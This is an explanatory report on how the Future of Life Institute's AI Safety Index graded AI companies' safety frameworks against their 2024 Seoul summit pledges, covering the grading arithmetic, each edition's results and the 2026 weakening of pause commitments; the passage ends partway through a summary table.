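# How the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded companies on their Seoul summit pledges

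## What the companies promised at Seoul and how the Index produces a grade

The AI Safety Index is a report card on how AI companies handle the risks of their products. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, has published four editions: in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Outside experts give each company a letter grade in each of six subject areas, called domains, and FLI averages the grades. One domain is Safety Frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a company states which severe risks it tests its models for, what level of risk it considers unacceptable, and what it will do when a model gets close to that level. Most of the companies in the Index promised to publish one at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

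### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. AGORA archives the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the commitments, "frontier AI" means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The companies promise to develop and deploy such models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The text then lists eight numbered commitments under three "outcomes".

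Outcome 1 is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They will:

- I. assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- II. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models are to crossing them;
- III. explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or by guarding its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft;
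- IV. set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- V. keep investing in their ability to do all of this.

Outcome 2 is accountability, and has a single commitment:

- VI. give people inside the company the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to stick to I–V.

Outcome 3 is transparency towards outsiders. Companies will:

- VII. tell the public how they are implementing I–VI, with some exceptions;
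- VIII. explain how governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in judging the risks and the framework, "if at all".

Only the framework has a deadline. It is also the easiest item to check, since this only requires seeing whether a company has a document on its website by a given day, while the other items require judgement.

Commitment IV contains the strongest promise, a conditional pause. A company should continue with a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below its thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards can keep the risk below those thresholds, it commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government included this promise in the opening summary of its press release. The wording does not make the pause depend on what competitors do.

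The promise leaves companies considerable discretion, though. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and assesses its own remaining risk, so a company with lax thresholds could keep its word and never pause. The preamble also allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to change as long as they publish the changes and their reasons. The pause is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading, a signatory could weaken even that commitment in this way without breaking the pledge. It is unclear whether the governments intended this, but it makes it harder to prove that a company broke its promise by rewriting its framework than by never writing one.

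Commitment VII lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would give away business secrets out of proportion to what society gains. Companies are still expected to share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". In practice, the companies decide what falls under the exception. Because the Index works mostly from public evidence, a company could tell its government a great deal and the public very little, keep to the pledge, and still look poor to a grader. But the exception applies only to accounts of how a company carries out its commitments, not to the duty to publish a framework.

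The signatories also affirmed a list of existing good practices, with no deadline. They include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The Index has indicators, its term for single items of evidence, on external testing, bug bounties and watermarking. It places these outside the Safety Frameworks domain and does not link them to Seoul, so the grades cover somewhat more of the pledge than that domain alone does.

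The pledge is voluntary. It has no inspector and no penalty, which leaves outsiders to work out who kept it.

### Who signed, and who gets a grade

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was updated with more signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The total of twenty matches the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a research nonprofit's comparison of published frameworks.

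| | Graded in at least one edition of the Index | Never graded |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Anthropic, Google (as Google DeepMind), Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Amazon, Cohere, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Joined by February 2025 | none | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| Did not sign | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | |

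Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, now goes by Z.ai, and the Index has used the new name since December 2025. Six of the seven graded signatories have been in every edition, and the seventh, Mistral, first appeared in July 2026.

DeepSeek (graded since July 2025) and Alibaba Cloud (graded since December 2025) never signed the Seoul commitments. Both the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) list them as "Not Signed". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek did join sixteen other Chinese companies in December 2024 in a domestic pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which strongly resembles the international efforts. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework, but unlike Z.ai and Mistral, they never promised at Seoul to write one, so an F in Safety Frameworks doesn't mean they broke a Seoul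 pledge.

FLI chooses companies by the strength of their models, regardless of whether they signed the pledge at Seoul. In recent editions it has chosen mainly from a public leaderboard, and in 2026 it also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. As a result, thirteen of the twenty signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, have no grade, and the Index can't be used as a record of who kept the pledge.

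### Who does the grading

FLI describes itself as an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from transformative technologies, especially AI, and it is also an advocate. In October 2025 it issued an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the latest grades by saying that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Since December 2025, the Index has included endorsement of FLI's own open letter as one of its indicators.

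A review panel, not FLI's staff, assigns the grades. The staff choose the indicators, collect the evidence and recruit the panel, which consists mostly of computer science professors, with some governance specialists. FLI says it picks reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

### From evidence to a letter

The December 2025 edition makes grades easiest to trace, because the Future of Life Institute printed numerical domain scores next to the letter grades.

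FLI staff begin by reading the companies' model cards (the documents that accompany a new model and describe its testing), research papers, policies and public statements, as well as press reports and results on outside safety benchmarks. They also send each company a survey on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing rules and the use of unreleased models inside the company. The autumn 2025 survey had 34 questions, and companies had from 13 to 31 October to answer. FLI can't verify what companies tell it and says it has to assume official reports are truthful.

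The staff then arrange this material in grading sheets, one for each domain. For every indicator, a sheet gives a definition, usually a reason for including it, and the facts about each company. For example, the entry on the Seoul commitments is a single row that lists each company as "Signed" or "Not Signed", with a line on whether it has published a framework and how far it has implemented the framework. Some of those lines are based on the company's own survey answer. Each sheet also has a grading scale that sets absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A or every company could fail.

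The panel received the sheets on 10 November 2025 and had ten days. Each reviewer gives each company one letter per domain, from A+ to F, and may add a short justification. Reviewers don't grade the indicators separately, and FLI sets no fixed weights for them, so one reviewer might treat vague thresholds as a decisive flaw in a safety framework while another cares more about who has the authority to halt a release. Not every reviewer grades every domain, but in this edition FLI required at least three reviewers per domain. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

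FLI next turns the letters into numbers on the scale that American universities use for grade averages: 4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, 3.3 for a B+, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domains:

$$\text{overall score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\left(\frac{1}{n_d}\sum_{r=1}^{n_d} g_{d,r}\right)$$

Here $g_{d,r}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gave in domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. In December 2025 Anthropic scored 3.18 in Risk Assessment, 2.43 in Current Harms, 2.65 in Safety Frameworks, 1.22 in Existential Safety, 2.82 in Governance and Accountability, and 3.74 in Information Sharing. These scores add up to 16.04, so their average is 2.67.

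The last step is to turn 2.67 back into a letter. FLI gives a company the highest letter whose value its score has reached, so Anthropic's overall grade was a C+ (2.3), even though 2.67 is much closer to a B− (2.7). Small changes in the score can therefore change the letter. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade on the scorecard from a C+ to a C (though one line of the July report still prints C+). If only three reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a single grade by a full letter, the overall score moves by about 0.06, twice OpenAI's drop.

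### How much a framework is worth

Safety Frameworks counts for a sixth of the overall score, so if a company's average in that domain rises by one full grade, say from a D to a C, its overall score rises by about 0.17. That is sometimes enough to change the overall letter grade. xAI scored 1.17 overall in December 2025, a D, and one full grade more in Safety Frameworks would have raised that to 1.34, a D+. For many companies, the same improvement would not change the letter. Even going from an F to an A+ in this domain would add only 0.72 to the overall score.

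Since December 2025, the Seoul commitments have also affected grades by a second, smaller route, as one of ten indicators in FLI's Information Sharing domain. The indicators have no fixed weights, so this one's influence on a grade is unknown. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, it would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and getting an A on it instead of an F would raise that score by about 0.07. FLI notes that this indicator overlaps with the Safety Frameworks domain, so a missing framework can lower a company's score in both domains.

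A company's overall grade is a poor guide to whether it kept its Seoul promise, since five-sixths of the grade comes from domains other than Safety Frameworks. The Safety Frameworks grade is a better guide, but it measures the quality of a framework as well as its existence, so a company can publish on time and still get a low grade.

### The four editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Evidence closed |
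|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 27 November 2024 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | 24 June 2025 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 8 November 2025 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 3 June 2026 |

The procedure has stayed much the same across editions, though some details have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) used a survey of 85 questions and lowered a company's transparency grade by one step (from A− to B+, for example) if the company declined to engage with it. This reduced the company's overall score by 0.05 to 0.07 points. For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), FLI cut the survey to 34 questions and revised much of the list of indicators. The list has changed less since then.

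The panel has also changed between editions. Only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four panels. When a company's score moves by a few hundredths between editions, a new reviewer or a new indicator may explain the change as well as anything the company did.

The Index's cutoff dates for evidence matter most for the Seoul commitments. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the first edition in late November 2024, more than two months before the Paris summit, so every signatory still had time to publish.

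## The December 2024 edition, graded before the deadline

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of the Index on 11 December 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had a safety framework. Meta, Zhipu AI and xAI did not. Their grades in Safety Frameworks averaged an F, although the deadline was still two months away.

### How the pledge shaped the grading sheet

FLI opened the grading sheet for Safety Frameworks by telling reviewers that all six companies had signed the pledge at Seoul. It then summarized the pledge in a few lines that covered thresholds, conditional pauses and the Paris deadline.

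FLI's summary makes the pledge sound firmer than the full text, which AGORA archives. It leaves out qualifications such as "as appropriate" and "if at all", as well as the exception for sensitive commercial information. FLI linked to the original, so reviewers could check the full wording.

Below the summary, FLI set out the contents of the three published frameworks under headings adapted from the work of METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI. METR's comparison of frameworks, first published in August 2024, covers conditions for halting development and ways of holding companies to their policies. The centre's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sorts its criteria into effectiveness, adherence (whether the company will follow its framework) and assurance (whether outsiders can check). FLI used adherence and assurance as headings.

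The headings still follow the pledge closely, covering model evaluations (commitment I), thresholds (II), mitigations (III), conditional pauses (IV), internal governance (VI) and outside involvement (VIII). No heading covers V, the promise to keep investing in risk management, or VII, on public transparency, though some of Anthropic's public disclosures appear under assurance.

The table below summarizes FLI's evidence. "Effective compute" is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

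| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Cyberattacks; CBRN weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biological threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
| When to test again | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every six months | After a twofold rise in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Aims for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning |
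| Who decides | The CEO and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who inform the board | The CEO, with advice from a safety group; the board can overrule | FLI lists nobody |
| Conditional pause | If safeguards aren't ready, use interim measures; if those fail, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Release only at "medium" risk or below after safeguards; develop further only at "high" or below | Put development or deployment on hold, or add other protocols |
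| Outside checks | A roughly yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures | Independent audits of test results, as often as the company chooses | "Exploring" how to involve outsiders |

Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and some of these thresholds meet that test better than others. Anthropic put a number on one of its thresholds for AI research. A model reaches it by speeding up progress so much that the effective compute of the world's best model grows as much in one year as it normally would in two. Anthropic estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. But its threshold for CBRN weapons is a model that can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

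Not every published framework was fully in force. OpenAI called its framework a beta, and FLI found it unclear whether the company had implemented all of it. Google DeepMind aimed to implement its own by early 2025.

After reading this evidence, the reviewers graded each company on the following scale, slightly shortened here:

- **A:** The framework rigorously guarantees that risk stays socially acceptable, and outsiders can reliably enforce it.
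- **B:** It protects society from unacceptable risk with a high degree of confidence, under robust external oversight.
- **C:** It will probably protect society, and an external oversight mechanism encourages the company to comply.
- **D:** It might protect society, or the company is still developing it and has not published it.
- **F:** The company has no plan to develop a framework, or its framework cannot prevent unacceptable risk.

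This scale is stricter than the pledge. Even a C requires some external oversight, while at Seoul the companies promised only to explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved. A company that carried out all eight commitments could still deserve a D.

### Low grades for the published frameworks

| Company | Framework published by December 2024 | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 1.67 | D+ |
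| OpenAI | Yes | 0.90 | D− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 0.80 | D− |
| Meta | No | 0.35 | F |
| x.AI | No | 0.35 | F |
| Zhipu AI | No | 0.35 | F |

According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel thought the published frameworks would have some effect but were not enough to protect the public from unacceptable risk. Reviewers found Anthropic's the most comprehensive because it included more guidance on implementation. They considered the other two too thin for an outsider to tell whether they would work. One reviewer wanted a more precise definition of catastrophe and clearer thresholds.

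Several reviewers also said that without strong external review, nobody could trust a company to report its own risk levels accurately. They rated Anthropic's plans for outside oversight the best of the three, but still insufficient.

The panel's comments on conditional pauses are the most relevant to the Seoul pledges. Commitment IV calls for "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold, and the panel found that none of the three frameworks specified its pause well enough. One reviewer suggested that outside events and expert opinion should also be able to trigger a pause. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, allows "additional protocols" as an alternative to stopping. OpenAI's rule is more definite, but the company decides for itself which risk level a model has reached. The Seoul commitments allow that, so a reviewer could find the pause inadequate without finding that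 the company had broken its pledge.

METR notes that companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Part of the gap between Anthropic's and Meta's scores therefore reflects work Anthropic did before either company signed the Seoul pledges, so the higher scores don't show that the companies that earned them responded faster to the summit.

### An F before the framework was due

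On FLI's scale, a company still working on its framework gets a D, and a company with no plan to write one gets an F. At the top of the same sheet, FLI described the missing frameworks as "still in development", and Meta, x.AI and Zhipu AI had also publicly promised to publish theirs by February. On a literal reading of the scale, all three would get a D.

The evidence was strongest for x.AI, which had answered a survey from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Asked whether it specifies in advance how much risk it will tolerate, x.AI replied that it would do so in its "upcoming 'RSP'", using the abbreviation for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It also said it would withhold a model's weights, restrict fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model) and screen customers if the model had the knowledge of an expert virologist or could carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.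 FLI summarised these answers in a footnote to the grading sheet, so the reviewers had access to them.

The answers were quite informal, though. Dan Hendrycks, x.AI's safety adviser, seems to have written at least some of them, since one begins "I, Dan". x.AI also told FLI that it had no safety team yet and was only starting interviews. When asked about testing for dangerous capabilities during training, it answered that the question did not apply because its models were "not frontier". Most of the Seoul commitments concern only frontier models, so by that reasoning they would not yet have covered x.AI's products.

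Zhipu AI answered the same questions about thresholds with "Not convenient to disclose", and the only numerical limit it gave was a leakage rate of 0.02% for content security. Meta sent FLI a list of papers and blog posts, mostly about its Llama models, and did not mention a coming framework. So although all three companies had signed the pledge, x.AI had a better claim to a D than the other two. The panel nevertheless gave all three the same average, 0.35.

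The 0.35 average suggests that half the reviewers who graded these companies gave them no credit (an F, worth 0) and half gave them a D− (worth 0.7). FLI says that at least four of the seven reviewers graded each domain, and with four to seven grades, no other mix of letters averages 0.35. This is an inference, because FLI has not published the individual grades.

The reviewers' grades are defensible. FLI called its scale "rough", asked them to weigh the evidence by their own judgement and invited them to use anything else they knew about the companies. For Meta, x.AI and Zhipu AI, they had no document to assess. All three already had advanced models on the market, and a framework that might appear in two months did not reduce the risks of those models in the meantime.

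A literal reading of the scale would also have ranked the three companies without frameworks above two that had them, because a plain D is worth 1.0, while OpenAI got 0.90 and Google DeepMind 0.80. The reviewers may have marked the missing frameworks down to avoid this, although FLI doesn't report anyone giving it as a reason. An F is defensible as a grade for what the three companies had in place in December 2024, but not as a finding that they had broken the Seoul pledge.

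### What a D would have done for Meta

The choice between a D and an F mattered most for Meta, whose overall score was 0.65, also an F. The lowest passing grade, a D−, starts at 0.70. If Meta had received a plain D in Safety Frameworks, its overall score would have been:

$$0.65 + \frac{1.0 - 0.35}{6} \approx 0.76$$

That is a D−, and slightly more than the 0.75 that earned x.AI a D− overall. Even a D− in this domain would have been enough, as it would have brought Meta to about 0.71. FLI did not publish these figures, which are simple arithmetic on the scores that it did publish. (Meta's six domain scores actually average 0.67, a little more than its published total. Starting from 0.67 would give 0.78, which is still a D−.)

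If x.AI and Zhipu AI had also received a D, they would have gained the same 0.11 points but kept their overall grades, and Meta would still have come last. An extra 0.3 points in any one domain would have lifted Meta to a D−, so its low marks in other domains also contributed to the F. But FLI's own scale supported a higher grade in Safety Frameworks than the panel gave.

The overall letter grade got attention. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists press coverage that includes a *Tom's Guide* article headlined "Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard". A reader could easily have taken the F as a verdict on broken promises, since FLI presented the Index partly as a check on promises. FLI's press release, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), quoted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who served on the panel, calling such evaluations "an essential step in holding firms accountable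 for their safety commitments".

### The compliance indicator

FLI checked for broken promises in a separate domain, Governance and Accountability. For one of its ten indicators, "Compliance to public commitments", FLI listed each company's voluntary commitments and any evidence that the company had not kept them. It listed the Seoul commitments for all six companies and recorded no breach of them, even by the three companies without a framework.

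The index did record breaches of other promises. OpenAI and Meta had told the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, but FLI noted that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded flaws in its models and Meta's covered only privacy problems. FLI also cited OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, left in 2024, complaining that OpenAI's leadership had denied the team computing resources. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

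AGORA's copy of the Seoul text also includes the promise about vulnerabilities among its good practices. FLI mentioned only the White House version, and did not list x.AI or Zhipu AI as having signed it. Yet FLI reported in the Risk Assessment domain that neither company had a bug bounty for its models. A stricter reading could therefore have recorded a Seoul shortfall for four of the six companies: OpenAI, Meta, x.AI and Zhipu AI. The companies could have replied that this part of the pledge has no deadline, though it is just as natural to read a commitment to "current best practices" as applying from the day they signed.

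## Which firms followed through, in the editions of 2025 and 2026

FLI published the second edition of the Index on 17 July 2025, five months after the Paris deadline. By then Meta and xAI had frameworks, but Zhipu AI still did not. For Safety Frameworks, the panel gave 2.15 to Anthropic and 2.0 to OpenAI (both a C), 1.5 each to Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (a D+), and 0 to Zhipu AI and DeepSeek (an F).

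FLI had also rewritten the grading scale. In December 2024, a company could earn a D for a framework it was still writing. In the July 2025 edition, FLI asked reviewers how confident they were that a company's framework prevents catastrophic risks. An A means the framework virtually guarantees this, a B means high confidence, a C moderate and a D low. An F means very low confidence, "or no framework exists", so a company without a finished framework could no longer expect a D.

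### SaferAI's four indicators

The evidence in this domain came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. It scores each company's framework on 66 criteria, grouped under four equally weighted indicators.

The risk identification score reflects whether a company covers known risks, searches for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm. Meta scored highest, mainly because it explained its threat scenarios in some detail. Almost no company had a plan for finding unknown risks. OpenAI scored 3% on that part and the other four scored zero.

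For risk analysis and evaluation, SaferAI wants a company to state how much risk it will tolerate, and then to pair measures of risk with measures of safeguards, so that when a risk passes a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too. xAI scored 57% for stating its tolerance, far more than any other company, because it used numbers, but only 18% for turning that tolerance into paired measures.

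Risk treatment covers safeguards, the evidence that they work, and continued monitoring. SaferAI gave Anthropic 100% for specifying how often it would test its models. SaferAI gave OpenAI's 2025 framework 0% on the same point, although OpenAI had promised in an earlier version to run new tests each time effective compute doubled.

Risk governance covers who is responsible for each risk, who can challenge management, whether auditors and the board are involved, and how much the company tells outsiders.

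| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 27% | 17% | 33% | 5% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 34% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Risk treatment | 40% | 36% | 23% | 19% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 38% | 16% | 15% | 23% |
| SaferAI's overall score | 36% | 34% | 22% | 26% | 19% |
| Review panel's score (out of 4.3) | 2.15 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

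One of the 66 criteria is whether the company has a policy of pausing development until its safeguards are good enough, which is very close to the conditional pause in the Seoul commitments. Meta scored 90%, Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI 10% each. But this criterion makes up only about 3% of SaferAI's overall score (0.25 × 0.65 × 0.20, the product of the weights at each level), so a company could drop its pause policy with little effect on its overall score.

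### Why the panel and SaferAI disagreed

SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, while the panel scored all three the same. FLI attributes such differences to the weights reviewers applied. One reviewer, for example, gave more weight to treatment and governance, arguing that understanding a risk matters little if nobody has the power to act on it.

That weighting would explain much of the tie. Averaging only SaferAI's scores for treatment and governance gives 19.5% for Google DeepMind, 17% for Meta and 20.5% for xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI stay well ahead, with 44% and 37%. Meta's advantage in SaferAI's ranking comes entirely from the other two indicators.

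The two scores also measure different things. SaferAI's percentages measure how much of a detailed checklist a framework satisfies, while the panel's letter grades reflect how confident the panel is that the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A score of 36% on the checklist therefore need not correspond to a C.

The panel found that no company had concrete triggers for a pause that outsiders could verify, or a reliable way to enforce one. This was harsher than SaferAI's 90% for Meta might suggest, but both judgements can be right, because a company can have a clear policy of pausing even if no outsider can tell when the policy applies. As in 2024, the panel was asking for more than the companies had clearly promised, since the Seoul text doesn't require that outsiders be able to check the thresholds.

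### When Meta and xAI published, and what Zhipu AI did not

Meta published its framework in early February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The date of version 1.1 is unclear. FLI's July 2025 grading sheet lists that version, and FLI had stopped collecting evidence on 24 June, but the December sheet dates the version to 14 July. The later date may be that of a new upload.

xAI's case is less clear-cut. In July 2025 it had only a draft, and the copy that FLI linked has the date 20 February 2025 in its file name, nine days after the summit ended. A file name can record a revision, so this doesn't prove that xAI missed the deadline. The larger question is whether a draft counts. The Seoul text asks for a published framework and says nothing about drafts. FLI urged xAI to improve its "current draft", but the panel graded it like any other framework and scored it level with Google DeepMind's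 finished one. xAI published a final version on 20 August 2025, six months after the deadline.

Zhipu AI is the only company that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) named in this edition as having promised a framework at Seoul and failed to publish one. FLI advised the company to publish the framework "promised at the AI Summit in Seoul". Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both received a zero, but DeepSeek had made no such promise.

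### Higher grades in December 2025, often for the same documents

FLI announced the third edition on 2 December 2025 in a press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Anthropic (2.65), OpenAI (2.55) and Google DeepMind (2.45) got a C+ for their frameworks. Meta (1.62) and xAI (1.50) got a D+, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) got a D− (0.88), and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got an F (0.55 each).

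Anthropic and OpenAI had each gained about half a grade since July without changing their frameworks. In both editions the panel assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. FLI doesn't explain the rise, but Sharon Li and Yi Zeng had joined the panel. FLI had also limited this domain to the framework documents in July, whereas in December it told reviewers how companies had applied them as well. Anthropic, for example, had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the stricter safeguards that its policy calls ASL-3, and OpenAI had applied its "High" safeguards for biological and chemical risks to GPT-5. Meta had not updated the documentation of its Llama 4 Maverick model to reflect its framework, and its score rose by only 0.12.

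If that explains the rise, the December grades are the better measure of how well companies kept the Seoul pledge, which asks them to carry out their frameworks as well as publish them.

Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, and the company's score rose the most, by 0.95. Reviewers praised the framework for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) to the risks it covers, and for early-warning tests meant to leave a safety margin.

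xAI's final version scored exactly what its draft had. It contained two numerical thresholds:

- The model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It should be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

xAI's two thresholds are easy to check, but the one for honesty is lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. FLI also found that neither threshold was tied to a specific safeguard, so it was unclear what xAI would do if a model failed. Under Meta's framework, the company would stop development if a model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but reviewers thought the trigger for safeguards was too high and the process for halting development was undefined.

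Z.ai received a D− even though it still had no framework. Reviewers gave it some credit for investing in a safety team and for saying it would disclose system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) to regulators if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. A passing grade in this domain therefore no longer showed that a company had published a framework.

### An indicator for the Seoul commitments

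The Future of Life Institute defines the Seoul indicator, new in the December edition, as a measure of "adherence" to pledges to develop safety frameworks. But the main entry shows only which companies signed, so Z.ai appears there alongside the five companies that had published frameworks, and readers can see the difference only in the accompanying line.

The Information Sharing grades don't separate the companies that delivered from Z.ai, the one that didn't. Z.ai scored 1.92 (C−), while Meta, which published a framework, scored 0.85 (D−), the lowest in the domain. Reviewers marked Meta down mainly for lobbying against AI regulation and for its leaders' dismissal of existential risks, which outweighed any credit for the framework.

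### The retreat from pausing in July 2026

In the fourth edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios led its coverage with this finding. But only Google DeepMind's framework grade fell, to a C. Anthropic's rose to a B−, Meta's rose to a C−, and OpenAI's stayed at a C+.

Some of these changes may be tiny. FLI published only letter grades for the domains this time, and Anthropic needed only 0.05 more than its December score to reach a B−. Still, two companies could weaken their pause commitments and get better grades. The pause is only one part of what reviewers grade, and they credited Anthropic's detailed thresholds and plans for outside reviews, as well as Meta's threat modelling.

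The evidence of a retreat is strongest for Anthropic. According to FLI, the company replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. The change came with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The pause promised at Seoul did not depend on competitors, so if FLI describes the new policy correctly, Anthropic's framework no longer contains that promise. One reviewer thought the change had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. The panel assessed version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, which separates what Anthropic itself will do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It also requires a risk report every three to six months, in which the company explains how it decided whether to continue developing and deploying its models, and this is useful for transparency.

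FLI says Google DeepMind has "effectively" voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework. The grading sheets partly support this. In December 2025 FLI described thresholds at which the company had to make a mitigation plan or suspend deployment until it had addressed the risk. FLI describes version 3.1, from April 2026, as a cycle in which the company develops safeguards, tests them, writes a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) and has an internal body review it before deployment. However, the earlier commitments may have been weak to begin with, as SaferAI had given Google DeepMind only 10% for its policy on halting development a year earlier.

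OpenAI's retreat dates from April 2025, when it published version 2 of its framework. Reviewers objected that the framework lets the company adjust its safeguards in response to competitors, but the panel had already graded this version twice, and FLI's summaries of the domain in those editions did not mention the problem. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it says publicly that it is relaxing them, if the change doesn't increase the overall risk of severe harm, and if its safeguards remain more protective than those of others. According to FLI's grading sheet, the framework still calls for a halt to development at the "Critical" level.

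The case against Meta is the hardest to assess, because FLI says the company has backslid but doesn't cite a passage. In April 2026, Meta replaced its framework with a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Its "Critical" level now includes models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, where the old version required a model to enable one uniquely. But a model whose deployment could uniquely enable such a scenario now reaches that level only if Meta can't mitigate the risk in its planned deployment. In its advice to companies, FLI asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat on pausing.

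xAI is not on the list of companies that retreated, but this is hardly to its credit. Reviewers considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because it had not said who would make decisions or who would oversee them. Its framework was still the one from August 2025, and its grade slipped to a D.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. No company offered to stop first. FLI points out that their support depends on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

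By this time, companies also had legal reasons to publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it. FLI links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching American and European compliance deadlines, so they can't all be credited to the Seoul pledges.

### Two signatories without a framework

Mistral came last in its first appearance in the Index, with an overall score of 0.33. It got an F for Safety Frameworks because it had not published a framework. Z.ai had not published one either, sixteen months after the deadline, but it kept its D−. Alibaba Cloud rose to a D−. Reviewers gave both Chinese companies a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.

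FLI says that companies without frameworks also received some credit in this domain for signing relevant safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic". To show what such companies had agreed to, FLI quoted the Seoul text for Mistral and the domestic Chinese pledge for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It did not mention in that part of the grading sheet that Z.ai had also signed at Seoul. In July 2025 FLI had reminded Z.ai of its promise, but a year later it gave the company the same advice on frameworks, word for word, as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had never made that promise.

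The table below shows each company's record, with its grades for Safety Frameworks. A dash means that the company was not in that edition.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework published | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Before December 2024 | D+ | C | C+ | B− |
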